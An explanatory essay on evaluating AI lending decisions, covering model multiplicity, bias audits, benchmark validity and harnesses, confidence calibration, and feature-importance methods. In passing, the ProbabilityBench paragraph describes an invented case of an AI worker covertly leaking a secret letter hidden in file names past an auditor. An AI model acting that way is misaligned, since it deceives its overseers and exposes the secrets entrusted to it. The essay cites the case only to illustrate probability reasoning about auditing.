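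It is also easy to misread. The 40% is the minimum chance that a model from this process decides her case wrongly. It isn't the chance that her actual refusal was wrong. Once the lender has picked a model and the model has refused her, the refusal is wrong if approval was correct and right otherwise, and the vote doesn't settle which. What the vote does undermine is the claim that accuracy justified this particular answer, because eight models with the same accuracy gave the opposite one. (Whether that is enough to reverse a decision is a separate matter.)

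Two of these 20 models picked at random would give her the same result 49% of the time, compared with an average of 91% in the Catalan study. Black, Leino and Fredrikson propose a method that would give no answer in her case. The models vote, and the system returns a result only if the majority is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With 20 models, the vote must be at least 15 to 5, so 12 to 8 counts as a toss-up. On the Taiwanese credit data, groups of 20 models gave no answer in about 2% of cases, and in the rest every group gave the same result.

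In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) want deployers to receive this kind of information routinely. They read the EU's AI Act as requiring developers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They propose measuring individual performance by how much retrained models disagree about a person, partly because this requires only more training runs and no special technique. An employee who saw that the models had split 12 to 8 on a refusal would at least know that the file was worth reading.

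Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medical diagnosis, distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a prediction is right, from multiplicity, which is whether an equally valid model could have made a different one. Models can agree and all be wrong, which Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) give in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* as a reason not to rely on consistency alone when choosing which cases to send to a human. In the applicant's real case, the payslip reader would have given all 20 models the figure of 2,100. Had they all refused her, the formula would have given a minimum error rate of zero, even though the refusal would have been a mistake.

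### Where group figures are the right evidence

When a complaint is about the system as a whole, an aggregate metric is the right evidence and a single file is nearly useless. Discrimination is the clearest example. A woman who suspects that a screening tool disadvantages women can't show it from her own rejection alone.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The audit must report the tool's selection rate for each group and an *impact ratio*, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. Say a tool advances 240 of 600 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. That fails the four-fifths rule, the usual American yardstick for adverse impact, under which any ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

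To match the men's rate, the tool would have had to advance 40 more of the 280 women it rejected, but the ratio and the figures behind it don't show which 40. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tries to address this by scoring each candidate twice, the second time with protected characteristics and their close proxies set to those of the favoured group. If the outcome changes, the case goes to a reviewer. On a standard dataset of census records, reviewing the 5% of cases that the method ranked highest caught 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. However, the study counts someone as harmed if the same rescoring changes their outcome, so the method is largely being tested against its own results. It also misses any proxy that nobody listed. It is still a better way to choose which files to open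 first than picking them at random.

Group figures matter in lending as well. Black, Raghavan and Barocas quote the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as it stood in 2022. Under it, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by less harmful means. Because of multiplicity, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity may well exist, which makes that condition harder for a lender to satisfy. A court or regulator would need averages to compare the two models. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Black, Koepke and colleagues, argues that companies in credit, housing and employment should have a duty to look for a less discriminatory model.

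Showing that a system is unfit for its job also requires aggregate metrics. No single case could have revealed that RisCanvi failed to identify 84% of reoffenders, a figure based on thousands of cases.

The same goes for a badly set threshold. The man with a 30% risk, whose real objection was to the limit, needs figures about people near it. Suppose 300 applicants score between 20% and 25%, of whom about 68 would default and 232 would repay. If a default costs the lender four times as much as a lost customer, lending to this group would lose 272 units and gain 232, where one unit is the cost of a lost customer, so the 20% limit is about right. If a default costs only three times as much, the loss falls to 204 and the limit is too strict. Moving it to 25% wouldn't help a man at 30%, but the same calculation for the next band up might. The overall accuracy of 89% doesn't help him in either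 case, because it mixes these borderline cases with thousands of easy ones.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some philosophers think that reviewers worry too much about explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out their case before arguing against it. Doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they work. Alex London argued in 2019 that, where the underlying causes are poorly understood, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one leaves some patients undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in trusting a system's result because a reliable process produced it. In Durán's account, reliability takes more than a good test score. A system that predicted criminality from faces would not count as reliable, however well it tested, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate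 criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without seeing inside the model.

The argument is strong in the lender's case. Suppose an opaque model would reduce the number of good borrowers refused from 800 to 500 without approving more borrowers who default. A rule that banned the model because it can't be explained would deny loans to 300 good borrowers, who would never learn that the rule was the reason.

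Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter, but his main reply is that a model's accuracy doesn't determine them. In one experiment he describes, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with the more accurate assistant (85%) did worse than those with the less accurate one (75%), apparently because they stopped making an effort. So a lender whose staff review a model's output can't assume that its final decisions are as good as the model's.

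He also points out that organisations improve by correcting mistakes, and that people can't find some of those mistakes without knowing the reasons for a decision. A person can accept every fact in her file and still dispute how the lender combined them, and an accuracy figure doesn't help her do that. Finally, some arguments don't depend on outcomes, such as the argument that people should be able to speak up for themselves when an institution decides something important about their lives.

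Buijsman acknowledges a weakness in this reply. In most experiments, the explanations that current tools produce barely improve how well people use a system's advice. He takes this as a sign that the tools don't yet explain much. He may be right, but this means the evidence against relying on accuracy is stronger than the evidence for current explanations. He also concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite these difficulties, those results are a reason to use it. He proposes using such systems in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without having to explain the model.

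Someone who cares only about reliability has as much reason as anyone to let the applicant appeal. Buijsman compares the reliability view with John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a verdict is justified because the court consistently applied a procedure that usually gets it right. Trials have appeals partly to check that the court followed the procedure in the case at hand. The lender didn't follow its procedure in her case, because it is meant to assess people on their monthly income and it used half a month's pay.

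## What benchmark results say about a deployed system

The accuracy figures in the review file describe the lender's scoring model, which worked. The payslip reader failed. It is a language model from an outside developer, and the lender may never have measured its accuracy. The file probably contains the developer's benchmark table for it instead. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring rule for comparing models.

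### How a score is produced

Suppose the table shows that the payslip reader scored 97% on a test of document reading. The developer collected 400 documents, including invoices, forms and payslips, and wrote five questions about each, with the right answers. The developer then chose a test setup, meaning the prompt, the settings and any tools the model could use, and ran the model on all 2,000 questions. Each answer that exactly matched the stored one got a mark, and the score was the average of the marks. The model got 1,940 answers right, which is 97%.

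Some benchmark scores are harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try, then combines the results across games (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean the model finished 40% of the games.

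To use the 97% as evidence about the refused applicant, the lender has to assume that her case resembled the test. The two could easily differ in all these ways:

| | Developer's benchmark | Applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy a figure from a document | Work out a monthly income |
| Data | 400 documents, including 30 payslips for full months | One payslip for half a month |
| Prompt and tools | The developer's | The lender's |
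| Model version | The one on sale in spring | The one running on the day |
| Result | An average over 2,000 answers | One number |

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

The difference in task matters most here. If her payslip had been in the benchmark with the question "What is the gross pay?", the stored answer would have been 2,100, the figure printed on it. The reader would have scored a point for the same answer that led to her refusal. The lender needed somebody or something to notice that the payslip covered half a month, which the benchmark didn't test.

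*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed ways to test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. "Document understanding" is a similarly broad label that could include copying a figure, knowing what period it covers, and spotting a missing page. A test of the first alone doesn't justify a claim about the others.

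Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and people selected the final 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its creators made.

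Almost every benchmark had at least one weakness. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined range. Just over half of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing results.

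These are expert judgements, and on 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, which could well include a vendor's document test. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular benchmark, but they give a reviewer good reason to ask what a test's tasks were before relying on its name.

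One of the review's examples, benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, is close to the applicant's problem. Students sit this mathematics exam without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how the model handles awkward numbers. A benchmark of tidy payslips for full months would have the same weakness.

The missing error bars matter when a lender chooses between products. A score of 97% on 2,000 answers has a margin of error of about three quarters of a point either way, so a rival product that scores 96.5% might be just as good. The margin is wider if a hard document tends to make all five of its answers wrong.

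### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory between requests and how much of the conversation it sees. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to how that harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

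OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The same model then scored 38.3% on the same games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Zeng and colleagues reached 95% with a harness that made the model write each game's rules as a program and test them.

The researchers reran every game that scored below 80, with the model set to reason for longer, and kept the better result. A lender can't do this with two readings of a payslip, because it has no score for judging which is better.

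Later models' scores also depend on the setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, at 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Astra reached this score with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next, and that it scored 70.3% on the standard harness. The setup can also change which model looks best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of Astra on the standard harness, at 81.2%, but is behind it in the results table, which lists Fable at 97.7% and uses Astra's adapter score.

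Both figures are correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version, explains that the standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. On the standard harness, that earlier version scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. A lender that runs its payslip reader on a cheaper setting than the developer tested can't tell from the benchmark table how much accuracy, if any, it has lost.

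The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts that providers use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." A reviewer can apply the same condition, because if the file gives the score without the settings, nobody can compare the test with what the lender was running. Even if the settings are reported, the lender's prompt will differ from the developer's, and language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

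A system with a high score can also have trouble with simpler tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's assessment, based partly on other users' reactions, but the payslip reader made the same kind of mistake when it supplied the printed figure instead of the income the lender wanted.

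### Old tests and new versions

Benchmarks can become less reliable over time. One cause is *contamination*, which happens when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well by recalling them. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even when developers act in good faith. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, where models did significantly worse on new questions of the same type. A document benchmark built from sample payslips on the web would carry the same risk. The applicant's own payslip was presumably new to the model, so a contaminated score would overstate the model's accuracy on documents like hers.

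Test creators can guard against contamination by keeping some tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on tasks it hasn't fully published. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on one such set of games, compared with 13.3% on the public games. The gap doesn't prove contamination, because the hidden games may be harder, but it shows how much a score can change with the choice of tasks.

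The best-known benchmark that is no longer reliable is SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix reported problems in real software. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed". In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test was no longer suitable for measuring progress by the strongest models. It had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. A programmer whose code always worked could have failed all 82 and scored 84%, when the best model was already at 80.9%. Models had also trained on some of the solutions, which OpenAI likened to handing out the questions and answers before an exam.

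A test also stops being useful when it becomes *saturated*, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6, scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even on the standard harness. A buyer who looked only at ARC-AGI-1 would have found no difference between them. Saturation can come quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026 to almost 100% by September.

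The model may change while the benchmark table stays the same. DeepSeek's model V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September, and an October version with a date added to its name scored 78.1%. A reviewer who saw only "V4.1 Flash" in the file couldn't tell which score applied.

An update that raises the average can still make some cases worse. Suppose a new version of the payslip reader scores 98% instead of 97%, a gain of 20 correct answers. It could have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If the new mistakes included half-month payslips, the upgrade would have harmed the applicant, even though the lender could truthfully report that it had installed a better model.

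### What a benchmark can contribute

Benchmark results can show that a model was a reasonable choice. If the lender compared several products on a relevant test and chose one that scored 97% when the others scored about 90%, it can partly answer the charge that it bought a bad tool. The comparison helps justify the purchase, but it doesn't support the figure of 2,100.

A benchmark can also reveal a weakness in the kind of task under dispute, but usually only if someone breaks down the average. The 30 payslips in the invented test account for 150 of the 2,000 answers. If all 60 of the reader's mistakes were on payslips, it got 60% of the payslip questions right and 100% of the others, and its overall score would still be 97%. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators analyse what kinds of mistakes models make and whether those mistakes relate to the ability they meant to test,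 an analysis that is often more useful to a reviewer than the score.

Poor benchmark results therefore help the applicant more than good results help the lender. If the system scored 60% on payslips, a reviewer has a strong reason to check the applicant's own payslip. A score of 99% would be only a weak reason to skip that check, because the test may not have included any payslips like hers.

### Testing the lender's own payslips

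The lender can get better evidence by checking its own past cases. It already has the payslips. If it also kept the incomes that the reader entered, staff can work out the monthly income by hand for a sample of cases and compare the figures. They don't need to recreate the setup, because the deployed system produced those incomes with the lender's prompt and the version running that day. If the lender kept only the payslips, it has to run them through the reader again, and the results are informative about past decisions only if it can still use the old version and settings.

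Overall accuracy on a random sample can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 applicants sent half-month payslips, and the reader misreads 30% of those but only 1% of the rest. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 half-month payslips, with about four misread, and about three mistakes among the others. A team that reported only the total would give the reader's accuracy as 98%, slightly higher than on the developer's benchmark.

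The lender should therefore draw a separate sample of half-month payslips. It can do the same for weekly pay, bonuses, poor scans and anything else that staff or complaints suggest might cause trouble. The team shouldn't just add these targeted samples to the random one, because it needs the random sample to estimate how often the reader is wrong across all applicants and the targeted samples to find where the errors occur.

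Much of the advice from Bean and colleagues also applies here. The lender has to define "monthly income" before checking begins, including whether it covers overtime and whether it means pay before or after tax. It should report the uncertainty in its estimates. If engineers use the misread payslips to improve the prompt, they need to test the new version on different payslips, because they have already adjusted the prompt to fit the misread ones.

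The scoring rule should reflect how the lender uses the income figure. An exact-match rule penalizes reading 4,200 as 4,199 just as much as reading it as 2,100. The lender can instead run each corrected income through its scoring model and count how many outcomes change. This check should include approved applicants, because overstated incomes could lead to loans that people can't afford.

Once the lender knows that the reader often misreads half-month payslips, it can check all 400 of them. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 13 hours and find roughly 120 wrong incomes, including hers.

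## What a confidence score means

A confidence score applies to a single case, whereas accuracy figures and benchmark results describe many. The applicant's file could contain two such scores. The scoring model estimated her chance of default at 23%, and the payslip reader may have attached a score of 98% to the income of 2,100. A reviewer could mistake the 23% for the reason the lender refused her, and the 98% for proof that the income was right.

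### Numbers called confidence

The 23% is a *predicted probability*. In one common design, a classifier adds up an applicant's weighted features into a raw score $z$ and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A raw score of −1.2 gives 23%.

The 98% could be a *token probability*. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the reader wrote 2,100 as three tokens, with probabilities of 99%, 100% and 96%. Multiplying them gives 95%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. That gives 98%. Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those characters after that prompt, not how likely it is that she earns 2,100 a month.

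Engineers can also ask the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right. This works even when the supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the number is itself generated text. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five.

Some vendors combine several signals into a composite score. For document readers that customers train themselves, Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* describes one score for a value's position on the page and another for its transcription, and advises customers to consider both. For this payslip, both could rightly be close to 100%, because 2,100 was in the box for gross pay and the reader copied it correctly. Other composites are harder to interpret. Adjudon, a small company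 that scores other firms' AI decisions, lists the ingredients on one page as a base probability, the spread of the probabilities and similarity to past cases, but its documentation, *Traces & Confidence Scoring*, lists content, compliance with policy and past patterns.

Even a plain probability can turn into several "confidences". Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested two models that choose between options the user supplies, and found three formulas in use. Applied to the scoring model's output for this applicant (77% repay, 23% default), they give very different results:

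| Formula | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Probability of the likelier outcome | 77% |
| The same, rescaled so that an even split counts as zero | 54% |
| One minus the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread | 22% |

(The last figure is close to her 23% only by coincidence.) She is more likely to repay than not, so a log entry that read "Refused. Confidence: 77%" could lead readers to conclude the opposite.

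*When Confidence Scores Lie*, an article by the software vendor Kognitos, makes the fair objection that entries of this type leave out the rule behind the decision. But it also explains a confidence of 94% as the model making the same decision 94 times out of 100, which confuses confidence with repeatability. The lender's scoring model, for example, would give this applicant's record 23% every time.

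### Calibration and how to measure it

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A default score is calibrated if, among people who score $s$, a share $s$ default:

$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{score} = s) = s.$$

The usual measure of how far a system falls short is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts cases into bands by score, compares the average score in each band with the share of people who defaulted, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of people:

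$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of people in band $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ the share who default. The invented lender's figures could look like this:

| Score | Applicants | Average score | Would default | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 7,500 | 3% | 150 (2%) | 1 point | 0.75 |
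| 10–20% | 1,000 | 15% | 150 (15%) | 0 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50% | 500 | 70% | 400 (80%) | 10 points | 0.50 |

The ECE is 1.25 percentage points, usually written 0.0125. A one-point gap among the 7,500 safest applicants adds more to it than a ten-point gap among the 500 riskiest. A real lender would know the outcomes only for the top two rows, so its ECE either leaves out people like the applicant or relies on assumptions about them.

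A low ECE can hide large errors. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a band in which half the people score 35% and half score 65%, while the true figure for all of them is 50%. Every score is off by 15 points, but the errors cancel and the band's gap is zero. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that changing the number of bands can also change the ECE. A model that gave all 10,000 applicants a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 10% of them default, but its scores would not help tell one applicant from another.

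### What 23% means for the applicant

If the lender's scores are calibrated, about 77 of every 100 people who score 23% would repay. Some of them may have low incomes and clean records, while others earn well but have missed payments. If the estimate is also right for this applicant's combination of features, about 77 of every 100 people with the same recorded data would repay. But those people would all share her recorded income of 2,100, and she actually earns 4,200.

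The score does not show which features produced it. It also does not reflect any doubt about the applicant's income, because the scoring model treats its inputs as correct. The score would be 23% whether the payslip reader reported 98% or 51% confidence in the income figure of 2,100.

The misread payslips might not show up in the calibration figures either. Suppose that 15 of the 300 people who score between 20% and 25% are there only because the reader halved their income. Their real risk is 12%, so about two of them would default, along with about 66 of the other 285. That makes 68 out of 300, or 23%, so the band looks well calibrated even though 15 people have scores about 11 points too high.

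Real systems have the same weakness. One of Brom and Weigang's models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 across all its Portuguese test questions and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

Checking more groups helps, up to a point. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the idea that a score calibrated within each racial group means the same for everybody. That would follow only if race were the right grouping for every individual and no other fact about a person added information, but in this applicant's case the length of the pay period did.

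The applicant's chance of repaying ranges from 53% to 90%, depending on which facts someone uses to place her in a group. This is the *problem of the reference class*, and it persists even when someone knows the probabilities exactly. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, invented cases whose true probabilities they could calculate. In one, an auditor checks whether an AI worker has leaked a secret letter by hiding it at a fixed place in a file name. The worker does this half the time, and otherwise the letter there is random. If the auditor knows the secret letter and finds it in that place, the chance of a leak is 96%. If the auditor knows only that the secret is one of four letters and finds any of them there, the chance is 87%. With eight candidate letters, it is 76%. All three figures can apply to the same file name, and each is correct given what the auditor knows.

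*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes a way to build models that agree with the data for many groups at once. Both suggestions help a lender that already knows which groups to check, but this lender had no reason to think of half-month payslips until someone complained.

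The applicant can set aside most of this debate, because a lender can't defend a probability based on a false fact, even if it can defend one based on fewer facts than it might have gathered.

### Who sets the threshold

Even a perfectly sound 23% doesn't lead to a refusal until somebody sets a limit. The lender's 20% follows from counting a default as four times as costly as turning away a good customer. In general, if a default costs $r$ times as much, the limit on risk should be

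$$\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 3$, the limit is 25%, and the applicant would have got the loan despite the wrong income figure. With $r = 9$, the limit is 10%, and the lender would have refused her even with the correct figure.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example of a bank that lends too little if its model overstates the risk of default and too much if the model understates it.

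Calibration can't determine the value of $r$, however. Brom and Weigang, who derive a similar rule for when software should hand a case to a person, say that which error is worse has to be settled with whoever is accountable for the process, and that this is not a statistical question. A lender that counts only its own losses will choose a different $r$ from one that also counts the harm a refusal does to the applicant. The limit therefore needs a justification separate from the model's, especially since a court may treat a score as the decision itself if the lender simply follows it.

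A written policy is a start. The documentation for Calibrated Explanations, a software package, includes a sample credit policy with a date, an owner and criteria for approving, deferring and rejecting applications. A reviewer would also need the reasons behind those criteria, but the sample has no line for them.

### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

Recent tests suggest that a reviewer should not assume the payslip reader is right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to 11 language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, a model had to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that its guess was close. The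 researchers compared these stated chances with official US life tables. For being within one year, the average stated chance was 34% and the actual chance was 10%. For being within 20 years, the average stated chance was 81% and the actual chance was 92%.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (one for a right answer, zero for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would expect 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's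 most recent models in the test, so a deployer can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

The gap between stated confidence and actual success can be very large on very hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that turned out to be valid tests, its average stated chance was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). It resolved 24% of the 17 problems it rated most promising and 7% of the rest. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is very different from reading a payslip, but the result shows that a score can sort cases fairly well even when its value is badly wrong.

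The accuracy of a confidence score also depends on language. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. A bank whose customers submit documents in several languages would need to check calibration in each language.

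Token probabilities are also sensitive to the prompt. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the text in front of them. The average token score was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, even though the share of correct answers was the same.

Deployers can correct much of this with their own data. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the ECE of four models' stated confidence was between 0.16 and 0.27. Fitting the stated values to the accuracy observed on a separate set of questions cut it to between 0.005 and 0.032. The lender could do the same with payslips its staff have checked by hand. But the correction may not work on different material. Brom and Weigang used English data to set a cut-off above which Jev, a commercial model, should be right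 at least 95% of the time. The cut-off reliably achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the test.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A confidence score is most useful for choosing which cases a person should look at. The lender could let software approve everyone below 15% and refuse everyone above 25%, and send the cases in between to an employee. If 500 people score between 15% and 20%, adding the 300 just above the limit makes 800 files, or 200 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The applicant's file, at 23%, would be among them. An employee who opened the payslip instead of just confirming the score would see that it covered half a month, correct the income and approve the loan.

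For this to work, the scores have to separate the cases likely to go wrong from the rest, and calibration alone doesn't ensure that. ICLR Blogposts compares two calibrated scores for an image classifier that is right half the time. One gives every image a confidence of 50%, so it doesn't help anyone decide which images to check. The other gives half the images 80% and the rest 20%, so a person can take over the ones scored 20%.

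The lender also has to leave some margin when it chooses its cut-offs. Suppose it wants at least 95% of the decisions that software makes alone to be correct. If it picks the most permissive cut-off that reached 95% in a sample of past cases, the true figure will often be lower because of chance variation in the sample. In 147 of 190 evaluations by Brom and Weigang, this method missed its target more often than the 5% of the time they would tolerate, while a stricter method that allowed for sampling error never did. Under another strict rule, a lender needs at least 58 sampled cases above the cut-off to promise 95% accuracy, and 298 to promise 99%, even if every one of them was correct.

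The band from 15% to 25% would have caught the applicant's case partly by luck. It selects people close to the limit, whether or not anything in their files is doubtful. If the misread income had pushed her score to 31%, the software would have refused her and nobody would have opened the payslip, even though the error would have distorted her score more. The band would also miss a man whose overstated income brought his score down to 8%, and the lender might give him a loan he can't afford.

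Checking only the incomes to which the payslip reader gave low confidence scores wouldn't have helped her, because a score of 98% would pass most cut-offs. Some errors come with even higher confidence. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, Jev gave 728 of its 1,000 answers a probability that rounded to 1.00, and four of those were wrong. That is a very good record, but at the same rate a lender processing 10,000 payslips would have about 40 wrong incomes marked as certain.

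The lender needs a rule based on the document to catch payslips like hers reliably. Software could compare the start and end dates of the pay period and send anything shorter than a month to an employee, regardless of the confidence scores. In the invented case, this rule would send at most 400 files to employees.

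## What feature importance explains

A team can draw a *feature-importance* chart to show which facts in the applicant's file produced her score of 23%. The chart has a bar for each input, and the bar is longer if the input contributed more to the model's output. A reviewer needs to know how many cases a chart covers before reading it. A global chart, which describes the model's behaviour over thousands of applicants, can look almost the same as a local chart, which describes a single score.

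### Importance across all applicants

*Permutation importance* is a common way to make a global chart. The lender's team starts with the model's accuracy, 89%. It then shuffles the column of recorded incomes, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income but keeps the rest of her record. The team scores everyone again, and if accuracy falls to 85%, the importance of income is four percentage points. The team puts the incomes back and does the same with missed payments and every other column, usually shuffling each column several times and averaging the results. The statistician Leo Breiman published this method in 2001.

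The calculation requires known outcomes, so a real lender could run it only on people it had approved. It can also fail to show what decided a particular case. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 applicants have a past bankruptcy. Shuffling that column changes about 100 records, so accuracy can't fall by more than about one percentage point, even if bankruptcy alone decided all 50 cases. If the data include both monthly and yearly income, shuffling either one leaves the other unchanged, so both can look unimportant.

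A global feature importance chart can confirm that the model relies heavily on income, but it can't show that someone misread the refused applicant's payslip.

### Importance in one case

LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for explaining a single score. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which dates from 2016, makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, with a little more income or one fewer missed payment, and has the lender's model score each one. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence, and the weights serve as the explanation.

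Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, write the task as

$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(x') = e^{-D(x,x')^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $f$ is the lender's model, $g$ the simple formula, $x'$ an altered copy and $D$ its distance from the real record $x$. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of features in the formula small. Near the applicant's record, LIME might find that the risk of default falls by about half a point for every extra 100 of monthly income.

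Someone has to choose $\sigma$, which sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, and there is no correct value. If income matters little above 5,000, a large $\sigma$ gives influence to many copies with incomes above that level, and the weight on income shrinks.

SHAP estimates *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Suppose the average is 10%, and only income and a missed payment matter. If the lender knew only the applicant's recorded income, it would expect a score of 14%. If it knew only about the missed payment, it would expect 13%. With both, the score is 23%.

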